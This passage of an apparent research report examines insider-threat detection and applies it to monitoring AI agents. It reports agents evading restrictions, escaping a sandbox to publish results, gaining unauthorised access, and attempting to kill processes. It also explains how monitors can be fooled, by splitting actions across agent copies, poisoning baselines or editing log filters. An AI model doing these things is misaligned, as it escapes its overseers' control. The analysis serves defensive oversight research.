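| Kausar and colleagues, simple rules | 252 users over 501 days; no separate test period | 100% of insiders | About 53% of harmless user-days | About 81 a day |
| Kausar and colleagues, several kinds of evidence | The same | 81% of insiders | About 4% of harmless user-days | About 7 a day |
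| Flynt | 3 insiders over 51 days; no training | At most 2 of 3 insiders at the first stage | 2.1% and 81.3% for two models with the same final score | 3 and 41 people in all |
| *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach* | 381 normal and 4 insider logs | 4 of 4 | Slightly above 10% for one model | About 40 false alerts in all for that model |

Alghamdi and colleagues use language models in two stages. The first model scores each window on 17 risks, such as after-hours activity and use of removable drives. The second reads the scores in order and marks each window as harmful or harmless. The researchers took each insider's longest burst of harmful activity from version 5.2, with up to 30 harmless windows on either side, so 46% of the sample was harmful.

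The best version found 94.47% of the harmful windows, and 48.55% of the windows it flagged were harmful. Its F1 score, which combines these two measures, was 64.1%. Marking every window in the same sample as harmful would have given an F1 score of 63.1%, so the result comes mostly from the sample's composition. Alghamdi and colleagues show that the system's choices are better than chance, and they make no claim about its false-alarm rate in practice. That rate might be lower away from attacks, because under the second model's instructions a low-risk window surrounded by high-risk ones can be harmful. If the system still flagged 86% of harmless windows, as it did in the sample, it would flag nearly 6,000 windows a day in these 99 people's logs, although many of them would overlap.

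The study also tested whether adding each user's history as a personal baseline improved detection. With the larger of its two models in both stages, adding history cut the number of harmless windows flagged from 4,490 to 3,447, but recall, the share of harmful windows flagged, fell from about 90% to 73%. With the smaller model producing the risk scores, adding history improved the F1 score by three to four points.

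Kausar and colleagues' comparison is more useful because it reports false alarms per day. They took 252 users from version 4.2 and judged each user's activity one day at a time. Of the 76,622 user-days, 966 were harmful. Their simple rules caught every insider but produced about 80 false alarms a day. A second system raised an alarm only when several kinds of evidence agreed, such as unusual file copying followed by an external email. It cut false alarms to 6.32 a day and still found 81% of the insiders.

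This would probably be a large improvement for a small team of analysts. The recall figures are consistent with a subset of 252 users that includes all 70 insiders, more than a quarter of the total. If so, the second system found 57 of the 70 and wrongly flagged 42 other people. It detected only about a fifth of the harmful days, so it would often have missed the day the damage occurred. At the same false-positive rate, an organisation with 1,000 people active each day would get about 42 false alarms a day. Kausar and colleagues also call CERT a real enterprise dataset, but it is synthetic, so the test is weaker evidence about real organisations than they suggest.

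Waiting for more evidence delays the alarm. In a separate simulation by Kausar and colleagues, the stricter system reduced false alarms from 33.7 to 0.2 per run but raised the average time to detection from about 20 steps to 53. They recommend that operators immediately block high-risk actions on critical systems or ask for extra proof of identity, and reserve the slower method for investigations. Immediate blocking matters most where a loss is irreversible, as with stolen model weights.

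*OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) simulates a company in which a program controls the facts and language models write only the text of messages and documents. Three insiders account for 106 of the 2,904 records. The data include thefts spread over several days and a phone scam in which the attacker's login appears under the victim's name.

Flynt tested ten language models as detectors that first decided whom to investigate and then gave a verdict on each case. Two models had the same verdict F1 score of 0.80, but their false-positive rates on harmless activity were 2.1% and 81.3%. The first referred 3 people for investigation and the second referred 41. An operator who compared only their F1 scores would miss this difference in workload.

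One of Flynt's three insiders carelessly left credentials in a description of a code change. The detection process required two different signals before forwarding a case, and this mistake produced only one, so no model could catch it under that rule, however well it analyzed the logs. A rule that requires several signals has the same problem with an agent that reads one key or changes one line of a log filter. Reviewing actions on critical assets individually can catch cases that accumulated scores miss.

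*An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o on 385 logs. Both models found all four insider logs, but one of them also flagged slightly more than 10% of the normal logs, or about ten false alarms for every real case. The paper notes that a model could reach nearly perfect accuracy by calling every log harmless. In this test, such a model would be 99% accurate but miss all four insider logs. Finding all four is also weak evidence of high recall, because a detector that misses half of all insiders would still find all four about 6% of the time.

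Flynt cites a higher result from 2025, an F1 score of 0.8941 on version 6.2, from a language model trained first on general behaviour and then on individual users' data. That dataset has only five insiders, so even a model that detected all five could have a true recall as low as 55%, at 95% confidence.

### Whether knowing the asset's value helps

Several of these systems already consider asset sensitivity. One of the 17 scores in Alghamdi and colleagues' system measures contact with sensitive or restricted files, and Kausar and colleagues also use indicators of sensitive files. Harrell and colleagues include a rule against copying proprietary information to personal drives. Bishop and colleagues' untested AZALIA design gives assets the most weight, because it chooses whom to monitor largely by asset value.

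Neither of the two 2026 studies removed the sensitivity input and measured what changed. Alghamdi and colleagues came closest by training a separate statistical model on the risk scores to see which ones best distinguished harmful windows. For the smaller language model, contact with sensitive files accounted for the largest share of total importance, at 16.9%. For the larger one, it was use of removable drives, at 20.2%. These figures show that the sensitivity score carried some information, but the other file and theft scores might have supplied most of that information without it.

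Kausar and colleagues did remove other inputs from their system. Without evidence from email, its F1 score for identifying insiders fell only from 0.675 to 0.671. Without evidence from chains of behaviour, the score fell to 0.644, but recall rose slightly and false alarms dropped from 6.32 to 4.41 a day. Removing an input that seems important can therefore make little difference, which is a good reason not to assume that asset sensitivity improves detection.

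A direct test would run the same detector with and without asset sensitivity as an input, under the same daily alert limit, then count the insiders found and measure the loss prevented. Measuring loss matters because the input could be useful even if the detector finds fewer insiders with it, as long as it finds the more dangerous ones.

Even a clear gain on CERT data would need careful interpretation. Glasser and Lindauer explain that such data can show whether a system detects a defined pattern, such as unusually frequent use of removable drives, but not whether people with that pattern are more likely to be malicious. The scenario writers decided what the insiders would steal. If they assumed that insiders go for valuable files, a detector that flags contact with valuable files will do well, whether or not real insiders behave that way.

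### How far artificial insiders resemble real ones

Glasser and Lindauer had no comparable real data, so they chose most of the simulation's settings themselves and describe those choices as "largely ad hoc". They also found that their logs were much cleaner than the real logs researchers later used. In real systems, sensors fail and records conflict, so harmless users can look strange for more reasons.

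The 99 insiders in version 5.2 also follow only four scenarios, so a detector that has learned one scenario may recognise many people who follow it. Splitting the data by date doesn't fully solve this. *Insight-LLM* trained on activity from 2010 and tested on the first half of 2011, which prevents the model from learning from the future, but people in both periods can still follow the same scenario. Leaving an entire scenario out of training would better test whether a detector can recognise an unfamiliar kind of harm.

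Other researchers have tried to make the data more realistic. *Simulating Malicious Insiders in Real Host-Monitored User Data*, by Wallnau, Lindauer and colleagues, inserted fictional malicious activity into the logs of real users. *Chimera* (2025) used language-model agents to simulate employees and 15 kinds of insider attack based on real cases. According to Flynt, existing detectors averaged an F1 score of 0.83 on the Chimera data and 0.99 on CERT. The difference supports the view that CERT is too easy, although both datasets are simulated.

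The best evidence from live use concerns security threats in general. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) reports that customers at 208 organisations graded 1,088 alerts from a language-model detector and judged 80.1% of them correct, far more than the artificial tests would suggest. But the detector investigates existing security incidents, where attacks are much more common than in a complete log, and customers could not grade attacks it missed. Harmless administrative work that resembled an attack was one of the main causes of false alarms, as it would be for a system that gives extra weight to critical assets.

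### From employees to AI agents

The average user in CERT version 5.2 produces about 80 recorded events a day. An AI agent can take that many actions in a few minutes. At one false alarm per 10,000 harmless actions, a cumulative sum would wrongly flag the average user about once every four months. At the same settings, a hundred agents that each take 5,000 actions a day would set off 50 false alarms daily. To keep the number of alarms constant, the operator would have to raise the threshold *h*, which would let a harmful agent take more actions before anyone notices.

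A baseline built from a fixed number of events also covers less time when an agent acts faster. Alghamdi and colleagues' system keeps a history of 500 windows, which overlap almost completely and together cover about 510 events, or roughly a week of activity for an average CERT user. An agent that takes 1,000 actions an hour would fill this history in about half an hour. If it spent the morning copying model weights in small pieces, by midday the baseline would consist largely of copying, and the next copy would look normal.

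Suspicious actions are harder to detect when they are spread across many copies of an agent. If eight copies each take one of the eight actions in the earlier example, each copy has a separate sum of 0.5 and none raises an alarm. The operator could instead keep one sum for each asset and add the scores of every copy that touches it. This works well for a rarely used asset. On a busy one, each harmless action with a score near 0 lowers the shared sum by about 1, so ordinary traffic would usually hide the eight suspicious actions. Grouping copies by the person or task that started them would exclude more unrelated traffic.

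Agents also change tasks more abruptly than most employees change jobs. An agent that tested software yesterday may move a database today, so its own history is a poor guide to what is normal. It is better to compare its actions with other runs of the same task, much as a role baseline compares an employee with others in the same job. Operators, unlike employers, can run a task hundreds of times in a sealed copy of the system to see which files and credentials it normally requires. The comparison still fails if every copy of the agent has the same harmful tendency, because the harmful action will then be part of the baseline.

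## What records of human insider cases show

The insiders in most detection experiments are fictional, so the scenario writers decide what they take and how they behave. Court records and official inquiries describe real insiders, the assets they touched and how their employers found out. But these records include only insiders whose actions were discovered, so they are much better evidence of how a case can unfold than of how often such cases happen.

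### The CERT collection

The CERT programme at Carnegie Mellon has collected insider cases since 2001. It originally included a case only if a US court had found the insider guilty, according to *Appendix D. Insider Threat Database Structure* in The CERT Guide to Insider Threat. The collection then held more than 700 cases, and the Software Engineering Institute's *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats, Fourth Edition* (2012) also drew on more than 700. By 2021 Gardner and colleagues had more than 3,000 publicly disclosed cases, and the collection also included insiders whom a court had found liable in a civil action.

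Requiring a court finding makes the facts of each case fairly dependable, but it excludes most incidents. Gardner and colleagues cite a 2019 survey in which 60% of organisations had at least 20 insider incidents a year. At that rate, 100 organisations would have at least 1,200 incidents a year, while CERT took two decades to collect its 3,000. Many of the surveyed incidents were probably careless mistakes that would never reach a court.

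The collection covers fraud, theft of intellectual property and sabotage, among other types. In a breakdown of 1,515 cases, 28% of the victims were in finance and insurance, 20% were in public administration and only 6.5% were in information technology. Most of the evidence thus comes from organisations unlike an AI developer. Gardner and colleagues also count the five commonest ways of taking data out and the five commonest forms of sabotage:

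| Taking data out | Incidents | Sabotage | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 141 | Changing critical data | 135 |
| Removable media | 90 | Deleting critical data | 91 |
| Paper | 80 | Denial-of-service attack | 79 |
| Web | 61 | Inserting malicious code | 42 |
| Word of mouth | 42 | Social engineering | 35 |

Insiders most often take data out by email, and sending email is among the most ordinary things an employee does. Insiders change data more often than they delete it, and changes are usually harder to notice. Both findings are consistent with the idea that serious harm can come from actions that attract little notice. They are weaker evidence that insiders prefer critical assets, because the people who classified the data as critical already knew what damage had been done.

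Of the 414 incidents in the left-hand columns, 122 involved paper or word of mouth, which may leave little trace in a computer log. An AI agent's work is easier to record in full. The guide's charts don't show which assets insiders touched or how their employers found out, but individual cases give more detail on both.

### Robert Hanssen's searches

Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for the Soviet Union and then Russia in three periods between 1979 and 2001. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003) calls him the most damaging spy in FBI history. Information he passed on contributed to the execution of at least three people secretly working for the United States.

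In the early years he read paper files, some of them in a closed file room that nobody monitored. When the FBI learned in 1986 that the Soviets had arrested two of its most important sources, it set up a team to find out how. Document controls were so poor that the team could not establish who in the FBI had had access to the two cases. Asset weights would not have helped, because there were no access records to apply them to.

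By Hanssen's last period of spying, the FBI's Automated Case Support system could produce an audit trail of his searches, but the FBI didn't review these trails unless someone had made an allegation. From 1995 he was the FBI's liaison at the State Department, where he had a computer connected to the system. He made thousands of searches for sensitive information that his job did not require, each a short query from an authorised account. In the spring of 1999 he came across the investigation into his own spying, and within a day he had the name of the CIA officer whom the FBI wrongly suspected.

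The FBI identified Hanssen in late 2000, after receiving information that he was the spy, and arrested him in February 2001. The arrest came 21 years after he first sold secrets and nearly two years after he found the investigation.

A monitor that weighted actions by asset would very probably have flagged his searches for review. Files on active espionage investigations would be near the top of any list of the FBI's assets, and a liaison officer at another department had little reason to open them. However, the FBI had meant to keep documents from the most sensitive investigation out of the system, and staff uploaded many of them by mistake. A monitor that relied on a list of what the system was supposed to contain would have given those documents too little weight.

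The Office of the Inspector General concluded that an audit of Hanssen's searches would have marked him as someone worth investigating. He had repeatedly searched for his own name and home address, which would have looked odd at the time. He had also searched for the places where he exchanged packages with the Russians, but a reviewer in 1999 would not have known what those places were. A single search for a case file might have passed as curiosity. It was more useful to review his whole search history, which would have been much harder to explain.

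Another episode suggests that reviewers might not have done well. FBI computer specialists found and reported that Hanssen had tried to install password-breaking software, an action on a critical asset. He told the security manager that he needed it to connect a colour printer. The manager accepted this poor explanation from a trusted colleague, and Hanssen faced no consequences.

Review by access can also miss people nobody thinks to include. In 1993 a joint FBI and CIA team reported on the sources and operations lost in the mid-1980s and named 40 CIA employees who had had access to them. The list included Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who was spying for the Soviets. The report did not single him out, although the team had compelling evidence against him. No equivalent list covered FBI employees such as Hanssen.

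Tighter permissions would have reduced the need for review, but they could also get in the way of urgent work. Route Fifty's *FBI study* (2002) reported that senior officials lifted many restrictions on the case system after the attacks of 11 September 2001, only months after Hanssen's arrest, apparently because the restrictions slowed the investigation. In 2003 the Office of the Inspector General recommended immediate notice of unauthorised access to sensitive cases, and a separate audit to find employees who were checking whether they were under investigation. Route Fifty's *Auditors give FBI tech fixes mixed marks* (2007) reported that the Office's auditors found system security had improved but the work was incomplete.

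Hanssen said after his arrest that he would not have spied if he had thought the risk of detection was very great. His account of his own motives deserves some suspicion, because he was a convicted spy and the Office of the Inspector General doubted other parts of his story. But he did stop in December 1991, as the Soviet Union was collapsing and a new search for spies was starting, which both made discovery more likely. His behaviour roughly fits the inspection games' prediction for an adversary with a lot to lose.

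### Linwei Ding's uploads

Linwei Ding was a Google engineer who worked on software for the data centres where the company trains large AI models. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. That averages about three files a day. Some of the files contained trade secrets about Google's AI chips and the software that combines thousands of them into a supercomputer. His job gave him authorised access to this kind of information.

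Google logged employees' file transfers to outside storage services and used automated tools and analysts to look for malicious activity in its access data. It still did not find these uploads for many months.

On 2 December 2023 Ding uploaded more files, this time to a second personal account, and Google detected the upload. He told an investigator on 8 December that he wanted evidence of the work he had done, and he signed a statement that he had deleted all his copies. On 29 December, three days after he resigned, Google learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of a Chinese start-up. It then cut off his network access, searched his history and found the earlier uploads, the oldest of which was 19 months old.

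A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions but upheld those for theft, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reported a sentence of one year minus a day in prison and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

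It is less clear than in Hanssen's case that asset weights would have brought the uploads to review. According to the indictment, Google restricted the trade secrets to employees whose duties related to them. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026) reports that Ding's lawyers disputed this at trial. They argued that more than 160,000 employees could open many of the 105 documents at issue, that some had no confidentiality notice and that staff did not understand the labelling system. By convicting Ding of theft, the jury accepted that the documents were trade secrets, but the verdict does not settle how well they were labelled. If labels were missing or wrong, a monitor that based its asset weights on them would have ranked these files too low.

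Even with correct weights, a monitor would also have needed information about where the files were going. If 160,000 people each opened one such document a month, a monitor that reviewed every opening would have to check more than 5,000 a day. Transfers of the same documents to personal accounts should be far rarer, and few would have a good business reason. Bishop and colleagues' idea of pairing each resource with a way of using it would help, because the weight would apply to sending the file out rather than reading it.

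Of the evidence in these cases, the December conversation comes closest to measuring recall on review. Google had found a real theft, and the investigator had asked the right person about it, but Google did not find his earlier uploads until three weeks later, after news from outside the company prompted a search. The logs that revealed more than 1,000 files on 29 December already existed on 8 December. When a reviewer finds one suspicious transfer of a critical asset, checking the person's earlier transfers takes little effort and does not require judging whether his explanation is honest.

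The harm a theft causes is a poor guide to how important the stolen asset was. Prosecutors told the jury that the documents would let Ding skip large parts of a design process that had taken Google over ten years. The defence replied that he never used the documents or passed them on, and Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the ruling's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". The actual loss may have been small, but a more capable thief with the same files could have caused a much larger one.

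### The XZ Utils maintainer

XZ Utils is free data-compression software that most versions of Linux include. Like much free software, it relied on very few volunteers. In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful changes, and by 2023 was a trusted maintainer with the power to publish new versions. Two versions published in February and March 2024 contained a backdoor, a hidden way for its owner to run commands on other people's machines. The backdoor worked through the program that handles remote logins, which loads part of XZ Utils on some Linux systems.

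Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, exposed the backdoor on 29 March 2024 in a message to the oss-security mailing list. He had been measuring a database's performance and noticed that failed logins were using a surprising amount of processor time. They took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. Freund said he was not a security researcher. He found the backdoor 34 days after the first compromised version came out, before most widely used stable versions of Linux had adopted that version, but more than two years after Jia Tan's first contributions.

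XZ Utils, a compression tool, was critical almost entirely because the login program depended on it, so most lists of critical assets would have left it out. A map of dependencies, like the one in crown jewels analysis, would have shown this dependency and made new versions of XZ Utils a high priority. The login program depends on a small fraction of the tens of thousands of packages in a large Linux distribution, so reviewing every new version of the packages it depends on would be a lot of work but possible.

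Most of the project's work was public and anyone could read the record of changes, but recognizing the attack was harder. Richard Jones, a developer of the Fedora version of Linux, wrote on the forum Hacker News after the discovery that he had been in contact with the maintainer for several weeks about including the new release. They had worked together to fix errors that turned out to come from the backdoor. Jones was skilled, but he took this symptom of the attack for an ordinary bug because the maintainer was helpful and bugs are common.

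Jia Tan made an even smaller change by adding a stray full stop to a test. As a result, some copies of the software were built without a restriction on what the program could do if an attacker took it over. Lasse Collin, the project's original maintainer, removed the full stop after the discovery and called the check sabotaged. Before then, a reviewer who spotted it could reasonably have called it a typing error. The change closely resembles a one-line change to oversight code, and it suggests that recall on such changes can be low even when they are fully visible.

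The XZ case also counts against relying on asset weights alone. Freund was following up an anomaly in how the software ran, the sort that ordinary monitoring looks for, rather than reviewing a critical asset or a record of changes. An operator can also check deliberately how software runs. After any change to a log filter, for example, it can send the filter test records and check that the right ones come out. The operator doesn't have to guess at the author's intentions, because the test gives the same result whether the author was malicious or careless.

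### Cases that nobody recorded

We know about Hanssen, Ding and the XZ maintainer because someone exposed them. Insiders whose actions nobody noticed are missing from the records, and the gap is probably largest for low-signature actions. Suppose, for illustration, that 500 insiders act conspicuously and 500 take low-signature actions, and that employers discover 80% of the first group and 10% of the second. The records will contain 400 conspicuous cases and 50 low-signature ones, so low-signature actions will appear to make up 11% of cases when they actually make up half.

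Successful monitoring can also keep cases out of the records. If Google had blocked Ding's first upload and warned him, there might have been no trial. Court cases therefore include too many monitoring failures as well as too few undetected thefts, so nobody can calculate recall from them.

The same problem affects the evidence on which assets insiders choose. Employers investigate the loss of valuable assets more thoroughly, and prosecutors have more reason to take up those cases, so recorded harm would be concentrated on critical assets even if insiders harmed all assets equally often. Court records therefore cannot confirm the assumption, used in the earlier false-alarm example, that half of all harmful actions are among the 0.2% of actions that touch critical assets.

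The type of crime recorded for a case can change. The Department of Justice announced the verdict in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology*, and described Ding's theft as being for the benefit of the People's Republic of China. Less than seven months later, Judge Chhabria acquitted Ding of economic espionage. His order, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), found no indication that Ding intended to give trade secrets to anyone in the Chinese government. A database entry made in February 2026 would have listed the wrong type of crime.

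### Hindsight and the harmless majority

An insider's earlier behaviour looks much more revealing once people know who he was. In 1990 Hanssen's brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, told a supervisor about $5,000 in unexplained cash at Hanssen's home, and the supervisor dismissed the concern. By the time of the inquiry, the two men remembered the conversation very differently. The Office of the Inspector General believed the supervisor had heard enough to justify following up, but it reached that view knowing Hanssen was a spy.

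The case of the CIA officer whom the FBI wrongly suspected shows how this kind of judgement can go wrong. His behaviour was ambiguous and sometimes suspicious. Investigators believed that an objective, scientific process had led them to him, and they continued to believe this even though an extensive investigation produced no conclusive evidence. The FBI sent the Justice Department a 70-page report that presented him as a spy, and exonerated him only after it found that Hanssen was the spy. If Hanssen had never been found, the officer's ambiguous behaviour might still be recorded as warning signs.

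Case records also rarely include people who did the same things and were harmless. Dismissal is the most common source of stress in the CERT collection, with 375 incidents, but only a tiny fraction of dismissals are linked to a recorded incident. US employers dismiss or lay off more than a million people in a typical month. Over 20 years that is at least 240 million dismissals, or more than 600,000 for each recorded incident. For the rate to reach even one in 1,000, undiscovered cases would have to outnumber recorded ones several hundred times.

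Hanssen's searches for his own name have the same gap. If he was the only spy using the system and five harmless employees had also looked themselves up, one in six of the people making such searches would have been a spy. If 500 harmless employees had done it, the proportion would have been one in 501. The FBI could have counted these searches in its own audit records. An operator of AI agents can similarly count how often an action occurs in other runs of the same task. It can also mix known harmful actions with ordinary ones and give them to reviewers who don't know which are which. This measures how many harmful actions the reviewers recognise and how many harmless ones they wrongly suspect, without the benefit of hindsight.

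## What monitors of AI agents inside companies have found

AI companies can log nearly everything their agents do and have another model read the logs, which avoids one weakness of the records on human insiders. Several of these companies published results from such monitoring in 2026.

### OpenAI's first five months

OpenAI monitors the coding agents that its own staff use. These agents can reach some company systems, read the code and documents behind the company's safeguards, and sometimes try to change those safeguards. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes the monitor, which OpenAI built with its GPT-5.4 Thinking model. The monitor reads the whole session, including the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and their results, and the agent's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works). It looks for behaviour that conflicts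 with the user's intent or the company's security rules. Within 30 minutes of a session ending, it categorises any suspicious behaviour, rates its severity, and alerts people to investigate.

In five months the monitor covered tens of millions of trajectories, each the full sequence of an agent's reasoning and actions on a task. No real conversation triggered the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, and many of those came from red-teaming, in which staff deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour.

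A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, so people could investigate every one. The rate is at most one alert per 20,000 trajectories. Axelsson doubted that a detector could keep false alarms to 1 in 100,000 log records and still catch half of all intrusions. Since a trajectory usually contains many records, OpenAI's rate of moderate alerts per record may well be below 1 in 100,000. But a low alert rate doesn't show that a detector works well, because one that misses most harmful behaviour will also raise few alerts.

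The lack of any highest-severity alert is hard to interpret for the same reason. If the monitor detects only one in ten highest-severity cases, it would have about a 1 in 20 chance of missing 28 out of 28. OpenAI says it cannot yet confidently measure how many cases the monitor misses in ordinary traffic. The latest monitor performed perfectly in a separate test where an agent tried to sabotage code changes, but OpenAI considers that test easier than real use in several respects.

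### Why staff reports do not measure recall

According to OpenAI, the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported through other channels, as well as some that might otherwise have gone unnoticed. Those reports cover only cases that a person noticed. People tend to notice when an agent deletes the wrong files or openly ignores an instruction, and those cases are probably also the easiest for a monitor to catch. If an agent copies a credential and nothing visibly goes wrong, there may be no report to compare with the monitor's alerts.

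As an invented example, suppose that 200 trajectories contain misbehaviour, 40 of them conspicuous and 160 low-signature. The monitor catches all 40 conspicuous cases and 40 of the low-signature ones, so its recall is 40%. Staff report 10 cases, all conspicuous. The monitor therefore flagged every case that staff reported but missed 120 others.

Biologists have a standard way to estimate an animal population from two overlapping catches, and an operator might be tempted to apply it here:

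estimated total = (cases the monitor found × cases staff found) ÷ cases both found

In the example, the formula gives 80 × 10 ÷ 10 = 80, when the true total is 200. It works only if the monitor is as likely to catch a case that staff missed as one that they reported. Even if the monitor catches all ten reported cases, we can be 95% confident only that its recall on the kind of case staff report is above about 74%, because ten is a small sample.

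The operator could instead have people read a random sample of the trajectories that the monitor passed. If one in a million of these contains a missed case, they would have to read about 3 million to have a 95% chance of including one. They might need to read far fewer if they sampled only trajectories that touched critical assets. If one in 10,000 of those contains a missed case, 30,000 would be enough, though the readers would still have to recognise the missed case. Reading that many would take about 2,500 hours at five minutes each, and nobody knows whether missed cases are that common among trajectories that touched critical assets.

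A scan by Anthropic missed a serious incident because it left out the transcripts that recorded it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The company reported three in July, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth in August, while gathering material for METR, a research group that evaluates AI models.

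Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage filtered for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and left 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. This is reassuring, but four cases are too few to show that the search catches most incidents.

### What a coverage figure leaves out

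In March, OpenAI said that less than 0.1% of its internal coding traffic was outside its monitoring, mostly in custom or local setups. METR later estimated that only about 75% to 94% of OpenAI's internal agent traffic for GPT-5.5 and stronger models qualified for monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). The two figures cover different traffic at different times, so they don't show that coverage fell. METR also found weaknesses in the monitoring system. OpenAI says it has fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not checked this.

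Both figures measure traffic regardless of which assets it touches. In the earlier log of a million actions, 2,000 touched critical assets. If 1,000 actions go unmonitored, overall coverage is 99.9%, but if 200 of those are on critical assets, coverage of critical assets is 90%. This could easily happen if the engineers who maintain sensitive systems are also the ones who build their own tools. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed a gap of this kind, in which unmonitored, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources, according to thezvi's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*.

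### What the flagged agents were trying to do

OpenAI found that its agents could be too willing to work around restrictions to do what a user had asked. It has seen no evidence that they pursue aims beyond the task, such as self-preservation. In one case, an agent that had been denied access tried several ways around the restriction before switching to an approach that complied with it. OpenAI concluded that its own instructions to the agent had encouraged this. Rewriting the instructions made similar incidents rarer but did not eliminate them.

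*Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) describes a prototype monitor at Google DeepMind that analysed a million coding tasks. Most of what it flagged came from agents that had misunderstood the task or been overeager to complete it. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that certain unwanted actions by Claude Mythos 5.1 occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (individual outputs from the model). These actions were also aimed at finishing the user's task, and Anthropic's monitoring found no overtly malicious actions.

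The three companies' findings agree, which is decent evidence that overeager agents cause most of the misbehaviour that monitors can now see. It is weaker evidence about misbehaviour in general, because an overeager agent often writes down what it is doing and why, so a monitor that reads its reasoning can easily catch it. Agents that concealed their purpose would be under-represented in these figures, just as insiders who were never caught are missing from court records.

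### From single actions to trajectories

Many safety controls for AI check one action at a time, blocking actions that are not allowed and asking the user to approve sensitive ones. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company found this insufficient for a model designed to work by itself for very long periods, because the model often kept trying when it met a restriction. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user.

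In one internal test, OpenAI developers told the model to post its results only on the company's chat system. The model instead followed the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on and posted the results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. To do so, it got out of its sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks an agent can reach. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. A monitor that caught the upload afterwards could not have undone the disclosure.

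In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a control stopped its first attempt, it kept trying through a series of steps that could each look acceptable. OpenAI suspended internal access to the model and built a monitor that checks the agent's sequence of actions as it happens for signs that the agent is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary.

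A sequence of steps can be much stronger evidence of harm than a single step. Suppose that 1 agent run in 100,000 is harmful, and that a certain kind of step is three times as common in harmful runs as in harmless ones. One such step raises the chance that the run is harmful to only about 1 in 33,000. Five different steps of this strength raise it to about 1 in 400, because 3⁵ is 243. The increase is smaller if the steps tend to occur together for innocent reasons, as they might when an agent is fixing a broken login system. Adding up scores over time accumulates evidence in the same way, but a trajectory monitor can also use the order of the steps and the agent's stated reasons.

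A monitor has less evidence when the harm is a single action. An agent that does exactly what the user asked and also reads one credential leaves no suspicious sequence of actions. The monitor can still use the trajectory to identify the task and check whether it required that credential. This should raise recall, although in a run that lasts for days, the one relevant line may be easy to overlook among thousands of others.

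The new monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether the agent should continue. A pause can prevent a loss that a later review would only discover. However, the person deciding wants the task finished, and a pause offers no protection if that person is malicious, as in the Australian Signals Directorate's scenario of the employee who asks an agent to clean up the logs. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since been tuning it to interrupt less often.

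To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed actions to be of low severity. The test was limited because the model did not always misbehave again in the replay, and the set contained only behaviour that OpenAI already knew about.

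The low-severity label also deserves some scrutiny. In one of the missed cases, the model noticed that a resource had disappeared and began connecting to other machines under its user's account. It also tried and failed to connect to other employees' machines, with no good reason to do so. In another case, it issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out. Little or no harm followed in either case, so a low rating is reasonable if severity means damage done. A monitor that weights actions by asset would also have to account for what was on the employees' machines and what the processes were doing. If one of those processes was a logging program, the second case was a failed attack on oversight code, regardless of what the model intended.

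### What wider monitoring costs

OpenAI expanded its monitoring again in August 2026, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The change came after the July incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. Until then, OpenAI had concentrated on the workloads it considered riskiest and had not monitored all training runs in which models used tools. The new rules require monitoring for all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that involve tools, for models at least as capable as one called Sol. For Astra, they cover any use of the model with tools.

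The new system first uses small detectors to inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the short piece of text a model produces at each step. The detectors pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use progressively more computing power to examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. The investigators look for unauthorised access, data theft, destruction and attempts to defeat safeguards.

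OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, though this varies a lot between workloads. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company did not say what share of its total compute it monitors. If the share were half, monitoring would add 10% to the total.

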